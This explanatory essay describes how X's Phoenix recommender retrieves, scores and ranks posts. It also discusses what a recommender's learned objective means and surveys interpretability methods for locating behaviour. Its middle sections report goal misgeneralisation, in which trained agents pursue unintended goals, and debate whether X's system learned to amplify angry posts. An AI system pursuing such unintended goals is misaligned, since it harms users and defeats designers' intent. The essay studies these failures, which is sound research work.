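# Locating learned objectives and harmful behaviour in large neural recommender systems

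## How a large neural recommender decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Social networks, video services and online shops rely on one because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. For a long time engineers built these systems largely by hand, choosing which signals counted, writing rules and combining many small models. The largest platforms now give much of the work to neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters from records of what users clicked, liked and watched. When such a system promotes harmful material, there may be no hand-written rule that explains it, and finding the part of the system responsible becomes a research problem.

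X, formerly Twitter, is the most convenient example because it has published much of its code. On 20 January 2026, it released the code behind its default timeline, the "For You" feed (PPC Land, 2026). The central component is Phoenix, a neural network whose design X took from Grok-1, xAI's openly released language model. X added a small working copy of Phoenix on 15 May (X, 2026) and the weights it gives each kind of user reaction on 13 August (Antipov, 2026). It still withholds some parts, including the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules (Business Standard, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

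### Finding the candidates

When a user opens the feed, X's servers first fetch data about that person, such as recent likes, replies and shares, followed accounts, and language. They then collect candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store called Thunder, which keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The second is everyone else's posts, which number in the millions, so running a large network over all of them for every request would take too long. The system therefore uses a retrieval stage to find some hundreds or thousands of plausible posts with little computation, then a ranking stage to score those posts more carefully.

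Retrieval represents each user and post as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training arranges these embeddings so that users end up close to posts they are likely to react to. Phoenix uses a two-tower model. One network, the user tower, turns the user's data and history into an embedding, and another, the candidate tower, turns each post into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model measures fit with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With two-number embeddings, a user at (0.8, 0.6) and a post at (0.6, 0.8) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the same user and a post at (−0.6, 0.8) give −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. X scales every embedding to length one, so the result lies between −1 and 1, and retrieval passes on the posts with the highest values.

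This is fast because the towers are separate. The candidate tower does not use any information about the user, so X can compute the embeddings of all posts in advance. Each request then needs only one run of the user tower and a search through the stored embeddings. An approximate search method finds nearly all the best matches without checking every post. In the demonstration that comes with *Phoenix*, the technical documentation for the model, the search picks 200 posts from about 537,000 on sport. The drawback is that one embedding has to represent all of a user's interests, and the model combines the user's history with the post only in a single multiplication at the end.

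A post that retrieval misses never reaches the ranking stage, and a post that it favours becomes a candidate for thousands of people who follow neither the author nor the topic. Problems in retrieval are easy to overlook because it doesn't produce the order users see.

Before ranking, rule-based filters remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts already seen, paywalled posts the user cannot open, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts with muted keywords. Anyone can read these rules in the code.

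### Predicting what the user will do

The ranking network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence and uses an operation called attention to let each position draw on information from other positions. The positions hold pieces of text in a language model, but in Phoenix the first holds the user, the next ones hold posts from the user's history, and the last ones hold the candidates. The input for each past post includes its author, the actions the user took on it and the part of the app where it appeared. The small published version takes up to 127 past posts and 64 candidates.

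That published version takes identifiers for posts and authors as input, but not the text of posts. The network can use only the pattern of who reacted to what. It can still separate football from politics, because different people react to them, but nothing requires it to represent a post's subject, let alone its accuracy.

X also restricts attention so that each candidate post can draw on the user and their history but not on other candidates. A post therefore gets the same prediction whichever other posts are in the batch, and X can store and reuse the result. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code whose writer used AI to read the code, reports that X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds so that a quick refresh can draw on the same pool. Because the network evaluates each post alone, it cannot account for similar posts already in the feed, and X has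 to deal with repetition afterwards using hand-written rules.

The last layer of the network has several outputs for each candidate post, called prediction heads. Each estimates the probability that the user will take a particular action on the post. X's May documentation names fifteen. Most predict actions the operator wants, such as like, reply, repost, quote, click, share and follow the author, but four predict actions it doesn't want: "not interested", mute, block and report. The blog counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. The fifteen in the May list all predict the user's immediate behaviour, not whether the post is true or whether the user will be glad next week to have read it.

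### From probabilities to an order

Fifteen or sixty predictions do not yet put two posts in order. The scoring formula does that, by combining the predictions into one number per post:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the score weights. People at the company set them, whereas training sets the network's parameters. This difference matters a good deal for any question about responsibility.

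Suppose the network predicts that one user has a 0.20 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of replying to it. For post B, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.03. A is a pleasant post, and B is one that starts conversations or quarrels. The blog found score weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply in the August code. With those weights, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18, so B comes first. If the company lowers the reply weight to 2, A scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and B scores 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, so A comes first, even though the network, users and posts are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.5.

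| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | B |
| Like 0.5, reply 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | A |
| Like 0.5, reply 5; the user follows A's author but not B's | 0.15 | 0.135 | A |
| Like 0.5, reply 5; the user has a 0.001 chance of reporting B | 0.15 | −0.054 | A |

The third row comes from a rule that multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. The fourth uses the score weight for a report, −234. This weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have already made. The blog is therefore right to reject the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are so rare that the predicted probability is normally tiny, so it needs a large weight to have any influence.

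Operators can change a score weight by editing a configuration file, without retraining the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, about Twitter's first code release in 2023, reports that platforms tend to adjust these weights often and that Twitter had already updated its published file once since the release.

The system then corrects the weighted sum in several steps, which the blog lists in order. A post whose predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones drops into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. One post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, may rise to around fifteenth place, so that unknown material gets some exposure. When an author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so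 on down to a floor of 25 per cent. The system next applies the 0.75 multiplier, which also covers replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Finally, a procedure goes through roughly the top 150 posts and trades score against similarity to avoid a run of near-identical items.

Once fifty posts have been selected, a separate system checks whether X may show each one. It can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. The rules are stricter for authors the user does not follow, so a post may be hidden from strangers but still shown to the author's followers. Thirty-five posts are kept, and the extra fifteen allow for those that are dropped. The software that places advertisements may then move posts to keep brands away from sensitive material. The order on the screen therefore depends on a learned retrieval model, a learned ranking model, hand-set numbers and ordinary rules.

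### Training on logged engagement

The network learns its parameters from a log of what users did with the posts they were shown. Each record becomes a training example that pairs the user, their history and the post with the user's actions, such as a like but no reply. A loss function measures the error in the network's prediction, and the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a yes-or-no action the usual loss is the cross-entropy. If the head predicted probability p, the loss is −ln p when the user took the action and −ln(1 − p) when the user did not. A prediction of 0.20 for a like gives a loss of 1.61 if the user likes the post and 0.22 if not. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when p equals the actual frequency, so a well-trained head gives 0.20 to posts that such users like one time in five.

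Retrieval models commonly train on the same log, but their training moves a user's embedding towards the posts the user engaged with and away from others.

This procedure does not distinguish a reply written in thanks from one written in anger. Either one trains the network to predict more replies to similar posts. The log also contains reactions only to posts that the system showed, so current recommendations affect the data used to train later versions of the network.

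X trains the production version of Phoenix continuously on live data, and the copy it published is a snapshot of that process. Continuous training is needed partly because news dates quickly and partly because of how the network stores what it has learned. Phoenix keeps tables of embeddings for users, posts and authors. The small version has a million rows per table, and the sports posts from a single six-hour window would fill more than half of one table, so posts have to share rows. Two hash functions, fixed procedures that turn an identifier into a row number, assign each post two rows, and two posts that share one row will rarely share both. A new post therefore starts with values learned from older posts. Only new engagement can correct them, and the post may be of little use to anyone within days. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced the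 ranking path in the code that X published in 2025 and found a fixed age limit of 48 hours for posts. In the August 2026 code, the age limit depends on the source of the post.

### One network in place of many signals

X's earlier repository, *the algorithm*, lists separate models for many properties of posts and users. SimClusters sorted accounts into communities (some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, by Bekavac and Mayer's account), RealGraph predicted which users would interact, and TweepCred computed an author's reputation from the network of followers, much as PageRank does for web pages. A ranking model took their outputs as part of its input, and Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* puts the number of hand-made input signals in the hundreds. In the 2025 code, Phoenix was present but switched off by default, and an older model named Navi did the ranking.

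By January 2026 Phoenix had taken over. X claims to have removed every hand-made input signal for relevance and most rules of thumb, leaving the transformer to work from the user's sequence of actions. This is plausible for how the network estimates relevance, but not for the whole feed. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code computes a sum over 22 actions with score weights that engineers had tuned, and the filters, multipliers and reserved places are also hand-made. The judgement of which posts suit which person is now in the network's parameters, so outsiders can no longer inspect much of what they could once check signal by signal.

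X has not disclosed how many parameters the production model has, but it is deeper and wider than the published one. The published model gives an idea of how the parameters are divided. Its documentation describes embeddings of 128 numbers and a transformer of four layers, although the main documentation gives 256 and two. Three tables of a million rows with 128 numbers each make 384 million parameters, which at the usual four bytes each agrees well with the listed file size of 1.4 gigabytes. The ranking transformer occupies 3 megabytes, or about 750,000 parameters. In this smaller model, more than 99 per cent of the parameters are therefore entries in lookup tables for individual users, posts and authors.

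Other companies are moving the same way. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors on the fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was merging language models with the systems that recommend content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### The harms at issue

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and it lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. Three kinds of harm recur in the debate.

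- Rabbit holes are sequences in which a user sees more and more similar content on a potentially harmful theme, such as self-harm or extreme dieting. The design makes them easy to imagine: every post a user lingers on joins the history from which the network predicts the next one.
- Amplification of divisive or false content means that the system gives such material more reach than it would otherwise have. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that populist and far-right actors draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults, emotion and disinformation, and that a model trained on reactions absorbs the preference. This is an inference from how the training works, and the size of the effect needs measuring.
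- Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend what is already popular beyond what users' own tastes would justify. Well-known posts and authors have many logged reactions and so well-fitted embeddings, while a newcomer has almost none. X's reserved chance for authors with fewer than 1,000 followers is a hand-made correction for exactly this.

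## What a recommender's learned objective is

People who worry about these harms often claim that a feed "optimises for outrage" or that an algorithm "wants" users to keep scrolling. Whether such a claim is true depends on which of at least five meanings of "objective" the speaker has in mind. Evidence that a system has an objective in one sense is often no evidence that it has the same objective in another.

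### Five meanings of "objective"

One meaning of "objective" is what the company's managers hope to get from the system. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe this aim at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, as retention, meaning that users come back, which raises the number of people active each day. Retention is an awkward training target because signs of return are rare in the data, come late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a study from the image-sharing platform Pinterest.

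The Pinterest team therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks and examined what those users did just before becoming active on three or more days in each of the following two weeks. About 4 per cent made that change. Saving posts and exploring related ones were associated with a lasting return. Clicking on posts seemed to be as well, but the relation reversed when the researchers controlled for how many posts each user had seen. A system that optimised for clicks could therefore work against the company's aim. The evidence is modest, because these are correlations and the team's statistical model scored only 0.65 to 0.70 at distinguishing users who made the change from those who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

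The training loss of a prediction head is a much narrower objective. It rewards accurate prediction of one action, such as a like, regardless of whether the like is good for anyone. Treating accurate predictions of likes as a service to users assumes that behaviour reveals what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this assumption useful but imperfect, because large logs of behaviour contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions.

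The scoring formula, with its hand-set score weights, is a separate objective. It and the training loss together make up the specified objective, since people at the company write both down.

A recommender's learned objective is the criterion by which the trained system actually favours some items over others, including in situations absent from its training data. Nobody writes this criterion down, so researchers have to infer it from the system's behaviour or from what happens inside the network.

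Finally, a system may plan towards a goal by predicting where several courses of action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of how much reward each situation brings. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make the results worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

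### Predictors, reinforcement learning and planning

A plain engagement predictor such as Phoenix serves a company's aim, has a specified objective and acquires a learned one, but it does not plan. It estimates what the user will do with one post and does not compute what the user will do afterwards. Showing angry posts may still change users in ways that affect later training data, but this feedback loop requires no planning.

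Reinforcement learning can change what the system favours, because it trains the system on the total reward from a series of choices. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to music recommendation at AI VK in Moscow. The reward was 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track the user listened to. Each further step into the session reduced the value of a reward by a tenth.

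Suppose track A has an expected reward of 0.30 and usually leads to three tracks worth 0.05 each, while track B has an expected reward of 0.20 and leads to three worth 0.15 each. A system that maximises the reward of the next track plays A. If each later track is discounted by a further factor of 0.9, A is worth 0.30 + 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.42 over the session and B is worth 0.20 + 0.15 × 2.439 = 0.57, so a system that maximises reward over the session plays B.

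The training method, REINFORCE, uses logged sessions to make each recommended track more likely in proportion to the reward from that point on. Because an older system chose those tracks, the team also weights each example by how likely the new system would be to make the same choices. On a public dataset of five billion interactions, they estimated a session reward of 0.631 for this system, compared with 0.605 for a model trained to predict the next track and 0.618 for one trained only on tracks that users liked or finished. These differences are small, and the team has not tested the system on live users.

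A system trained in this way can favour an item because of what tends to follow it. It need not plan to do this, because training has already built the effect of later rewards into its parameters. Matveev and colleagues then added a planning step. Before each recommendation, the system generates several continuations of eight tracks. A second network predicts how the user would react to each track, and the system plays the first track of the continuation with the highest predicted reward. The goal of this step is easy to find, since it consists of the reward that the team wrote down and any errors the second network makes. Planning raised predicted reward even for models trained without reinforcement learning. As the team admits, it used the same network to choose the continuations and to evaluate the result, so the increase is not independent evidence that users would be better served.

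We cannot tell from the label "reinforcement learning" whether a system pursues long-term engagement. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, a recommender already in use, learns to agree with an existing ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. Cai and colleagues trained a recommender on retention itself, and report that Kuaishou launched it in full and saw lasting gains in retention and daily users. *RecoMind* (2025) targeted engagement within a session and reports engagement gains from a live test on a video streaming platform. The Pinterest team gets some of the same effect without reinforcement learning by training ordinary ranking models to predict the total saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, with later ones counted less. A model can therefore predict longer-term outcomes without doing any planning.

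### Why behaviour does not settle the objective

Suppose a platform has shown 100 posts, each many times, to fans of a football club. Sixty of the posts are angry, and the fans like them 10 per cent of the time. The other forty are calm, and the fans like them 4 per cent of the time. All the angry posts are about the club, and none of the calm ones are.

One model could fit this log by relying on anger and another by relying on the club. Both predict 0.10 for the sixty posts and 0.04 for the forty, so both have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.262. A model that ignores both properties and predicts the overall rate, 0.076, has a loss of 0.269. Training therefore pushes the network to use at least one of the properties, but the loss does not favour either one.

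There are also endless mixtures. A prediction head usually adds up its evidence on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where going from 0.04 to 0.10 is a step of 0.98. Any division of that step between anger and the club fits the log perfectly. The models disagree only about posts that the log does not contain:

| Post | Relies on anger | Relies on the club | Relies on both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
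| Angry, about the club | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calm, about something else | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calm, about the club | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.064 |
| Angry, about something else | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.064 |

A model that relies on the club shows fans match reports, while one that relies on anger shows them quarrels about everything and moves calm match reports down the feed. A log ten times as long would not determine which model training produces if every angry post in it was still about the club and every calm one was not. The result would then depend on the design of the network, the training procedure and chance, such as the random values from which the parameters start. A network like the published version of Phoenix takes in identifiers and no text, so it may rely on neither anger nor the club and instead favour posts that a certain group of accounts has reacted to.

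Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, ran into the same problem long ago. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the rewards that would make an observed way of acting the best one, and found that there are typically a great many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a condition. Behaviour π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

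(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed behaviour and under action a, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires only that no other action would give the agent a higher expected total than the action it takes. Many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere, because all actions are then equally good.

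Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Rewards that differ only in their units or by a constant lead to the same behaviour everywhere. This kind is harmless, just as doubling every score weight in a plain weighted sum leaves the order of the posts unchanged. Other rewards agree in the situations observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as with anger and the club. New environments can remove this second ambiguity, and a researcher who is free to design them needs surprisingly few. For the football fans, this means giving the model some calm posts about the club. However, the theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally. A recommender is only approximately good at its task, so a strange choice may reflect a different objective or simply be a mistake.

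### Goal misgeneralisation

AI safety researchers call the harmful version of this problem goal misgeneralisation. A system that does well in training keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward was correct throughout training, but the colour and the shape always appeared together, as anger and the club did in the log.

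In another of their experiments, agents learned a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which is encouraging for platforms that can show a few posts outside the usual pattern.

In the same game, the agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how good each situation was. The second part gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the first part moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. Retrieval and ranking in a recommender also learn separately, so they may rely on different cues.

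Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation by a model's behaviour, so the model need not have desires or represent a goal internally. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour as performing the task well, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation and yet act in line with another goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more sceptical but also distinguishes behaviour from learned goals. It argues that the examples known at that time conclusively showed only misgeneralisation of behaviour, and that behaviour alone cannot establish which goal, if any, a system has learned.

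Misgeneralisation in a recommender is a different fault from a badly chosen specification. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward, while a system that has misgeneralised scores poorly on it. Suppose a feed is full of angry posts. If users reply to those posts as often as the network predicts, and the scoring formula weights replies heavily, then the system is doing what its operator specified, and the formula is the first place to look. If the network predicts replies that never come, because it has applied a pattern learned from football posts to political ones, then the fault lies in the parameters and the training data. An operator can check this by comparing predicted and actual replies for the posts in question, but outsiders usually cannot because they do not have the predictions.

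### Has X's model learned that anger keeps people on the platform?

In January 2026, after X released the Phoenix code, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at Leibniz-HBI, argued in a statement for the Science Media Center that Elon Musk can give X a political slant without any programmer writing one, because "his AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform."

Taken literally, Wiedemann's claim is about users staying on the platform, but none of the fifteen actions in X's May documentation is staying or coming back. The larger set of predictions in the August code includes the time a user will spend on a post, which is closer but still concerns a single post. The published design also has no step that plans to keep users. The most defensible version of the claim is about the learned objective, namely that X's system ranks angry posts above otherwise similar calm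 posts because of what the network learned from reactions.

To support that version, researchers would need to show that the network gives angry posts higher predictions than posts in a different tone that match them in author, topic, age and popularity. They would also need to show that this holds for topics where anger is unusual, since otherwise the network may be responding to the topic. Testing the part about keeping people on the platform requires a separate experiment in which researchers show some users fewer angry posts and measure how long they stay and whether they return. X had not published the score weights, the training data or the final model when Wiedemann made his statement, so he had no measurement of the model itself.

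The most important rival explanation attributes ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke, to the reply prediction and the weight attached to it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (August 2026) quoted Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who named the reply predictor as the largest contributor. He wrote that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". His account supports Wiedemann on the mechanism, because the system did respond to angry reactions by showing more provocative posts. It also suggests that the network may have learned only which posts draw replies, and nothing about anger as such. The remedy Bier described, a fifteenfold boost to the reply predictor for posts by friends, changes how much a prediction counts. He claimed that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but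 offered no data, and Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed.

Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that, in the study that prompted Bier's response, replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but appeared to carry disproportionate weight. This fits the reading based on the scoring formula, although outside measurements cannot distinguish a large score weight from a high prediction.

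Freshness could also produce the pattern. Hello AI explains that the network receives each post's age in one-hour steps, up to about 80 hours, and learns from users' behaviour how much age should matter. Breaking news is fresh and often makes people angry, so a network that favours fresh posts would show more posts that make people angry without relying on anger itself, much as the model in the football example might rely on the club.

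Anger may also draw reactions without keeping anyone on the platform. Pinterest's results show that engagement and retention can diverge, since clicks were associated with users returning less once the team controlled for the number of posts seen. Pinterest is calmer than X, so this does not refute Wiedemann, but he needs separate evidence that posts that draw reactions also keep people on the platform.

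### Does a predictor have an objective at all?

Some readers will object that a predictor has no objective. If a prediction head outputs 0.10 for a post that users like one time in ten, it is just accurate, and a thermometer that reads 30 degrees does not favour hot weather. On this view, objectives belong only to people, here the managers who want retention and the engineers who set the score weights, and talk of a learned objective obscures their responsibility.

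The objection is right about planning, and right that an accurate prediction is not a preference. But users see a ranking of posts, not the predictions, and retrieval, the prediction heads, the scoring formula and the selection rules produce that ranking together. With the same network, post B ranked above post A when a reply counted 5, and below it when a reply counted 2. The objective therefore belongs to the whole system, and we can describe it by what the system favours. This doesn't excuse the people involved. Where the predictions are accurate, the system's preferences come from users' behaviour and the formula the company chose. Where the network has to guess, as with the first calm post about the club, its guesses also shape those preferences.

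This reply works only if "what the system favours" means something. A useful description of what a system favours must be much shorter than the list of its choices, and it must predict choices that nobody used to construct it. Without these requirements, one could say that any feed favours exactly the posts it puts first, which is always true and explains nothing. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour: that it pursues some reward, or that it follows a fixed routine without any aim. In a small grid world, they assigned a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a reward to an agent that walked competently to where its goal used to be. They assigned 0.07 to an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

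They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments and is well beyond reach for a feed with millions of posts. A researcher can still run a simpler test in the same spirit by proposing a description such as "favours angry posts", working out what it implies for posts whose level of anger is unusual for their topic, and checking whether the system ranks them that way.

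## What it takes to locate a behaviour in a model

Suppose a video app shows teenagers many videos about body image, such as weight loss and muscle, and an engineer claims to have found the internal units responsible. A unit is a number that the network computes afresh for each input, unlike a parameter, which stays the same across inputs. The engineer may have noticed only that these units have high values whenever the network ranks such a video. That is a correlation, and the units may have no influence on the ranking.

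A behaviour is located in part of a model if changing that part, with the rest fixed, changes the behaviour and little else. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models write out, similarly requires a site where an intervention "reliably and selectively" changes the effect in question. The change must be selective as well as reliable. Lowering X's reply weight from 5 to 2 reliably moves quarrelsome posts down the feed, but it also demotes posts that draw friendly replies, so the reply weight is a poor location for ragebait in particular. Similarly, switching off the whole network would stop the body-image videos, but it would also stop every other recommendation.

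"With the rest fixed" means that the input and all other parameters are unchanged. Later layers still receive the changed value and respond to it, which can make the result misleading when one part compensates for a change in another.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, the engineer runs the network, then runs it again with one unit's value overwritten. The unit's effect is the difference between the two predictions. The choice of replacement value, called the baseline, can decide the result. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, and resampling uses its value on some other input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that there is nothing special about zero. A unit that is normally around 2.5 may never be zero in ordinary use, so zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any in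 training, and the damage may come from those unusual inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of disturbing a model do cause such abnormal behaviour.

Setting neurons to zero can mislead researchers about what those neurons do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked twelve neurons that had the most effect when he zeroed them. Zeroing all twelve cut the lead of the right answer over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. But when he gave the twelve neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the answers stayed the same. Their values hardly varied between questions (by about 0.12, around a typical size of 2.53). They supplied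 a constant that the network needed and, as far as he could tell, no information about particular capitals. A recommender could contain such units too, and zeroing them would lower the predictions for body-image videos, football and recipes alike. An engineer who looked only at body-image videos would wrongly think they had located the behaviour.

Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the baseline from a carefully matched input. For the video app, the steps would be:

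1. Take a real user history that contains five body-image videos, and make a copy in which five cooking videos replace them.
2. Run the network on the cooking history, with a new body-image video as the candidate, and save the internal activity.
3. Run it on the original history with the same candidate, but overwrite one unit with its saved value.
4. Measure how far the prediction has moved towards the one for the cooking history.
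5. Repeat for every unit, or every layer, of interest.

Say the network predicts a 0.30 chance that the user finishes the candidate video after the original history and 0.10 after the cooking history. If the patch lowers 0.30 to 0.15, it has removed (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 75 per cent of the effect. Patching in this direction finds parts that are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original run into the cooking run finds parts that are sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and that a patch finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two inputs. The engineer might find different units with a gardening history in place of the cooking one.

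Testing thousands of units will also turn up some large effects by chance. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports seven patching tests to find where a hint from an authority sways a model's answer. The initial scan looked promising, but patching the selected sites failed, and so did a test on new cases. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes a checklist for auditors to repeat a patching result with other baselines, measures, random seeds and inputs.

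### Gradients and Shapley values

Patching needs a separate run for each unit. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all units together. The gradient ∂m/∂a says how fast the output m rises as the unit's value a rises slightly, so the estimated effect of moving the unit to its baseline is

effect ≈ (a − a_baseline) × ∂m/∂a

A unit with value 2.0, baseline 0.5 and gradient 0.05 has an estimated effect of (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.05 = 0.075. This calculation assumes that the output changes linearly between the unit's value and its baseline. Where the prediction has levelled off, a small change in the unit has no effect, but removing the unit may have a large effect that the estimate misses. Yavuz used gradients to shortlist neurons and then measured the effects of real interventions on them.

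Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a network, the method starts with every unit at its baseline and switches units on one at a time, noting how much the output rises when a given unit joins. It averages this rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

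The sum runs over every set S of the other units, n is the number of units, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S have their real values. The Shapley values of all units add up to the whole effect, which is useful for apportioning responsibility. But v(S) still depends on the baseline for the absent units, and the number of sets doubles with each extra unit. Twelve units have 4,096 sets, and the 128 numbers in one embedding of the published Phoenix model have about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so in practice the values have to be estimated from a sample of sets.

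### Two units that detect body-image videos

Suppose two units, A and B, both respond to body-image videos. The network predicts a 0.30 chance that the user finishes the video when both units are on, and a 0.10 chance when both are at baseline. These predictions fit a network in which either unit alone raises the chance to 0.30, and also one in which the chance stays at 0.10 unless both are on.

| Measurement | Either unit suffices | Both units needed |
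|---|---|---|
| Remove A only | no change | −0.20 |
| Remove B only | no change | −0.20 |
| Remove both | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Start with neither, restore A | +0.20 | no change |
| Shapley value of A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | +0.20 | −0.20 |

An engineer who removes one unit at a time from the first network will conclude that neither unit matters. In the second network, the two separate effects add up to 0.40, twice the actual effect.

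Shapley values add up to the total effect but don't show how the units produce it. The two units can join in only two orders. If either unit is enough, A adds 0.20 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second. If both are needed, the reverse is true. The average is 0.10 either way, so each unit gets half the effect in both networks. But removing the effect requires switching off both units in the first network and only one in the second.

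Yavuz computes an interaction for each pair of units, which is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. The interaction is 0.20 − 0 − 0 = 0.20 in the first network and 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.20 in the second. Shapley values miss this difference because they average the individual measurements.

### The argument that large recommenders resist localisation

A pessimist can argue that no small part of a large recommender will ever pass the causal test, for four reasons. Training spreads each feature over many parameters, and the features overlap. Components interact, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Components also compensate for one another, so removing one does not reveal what it did. And embeddings and parameters change with every retraining, so a location soon goes out of date. Researchers have examined these premises mainly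 in language models. Phoenix is also a transformer, so the methods should apply to it, but the findings may not.

#### Features overlap

A list of 128 numbers has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works fairly well as long as few features are active at once.

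Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, at equal angles: body image at (1, 0), fitness advice at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). An engineer deletes everything along the body image direction by setting the first number to zero. This moves fitness advice to (0, 0.87) and reduces its strength along its original direction from 1 to 0.75, so the intervention is not selective. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) derives a more general difficulty from superposition, which is that a large model has so many combinations of connections that quite different ones must produce almost the same output. A model that prefers its answer by a clear margin will then give the same answer with each of them.

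The objection is that a direction can be a location. A feature may involve every activation in a layer and still be one direction, whose strength an engineer can raise or lower. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite overlapping activity as separate features, depend on this idea.

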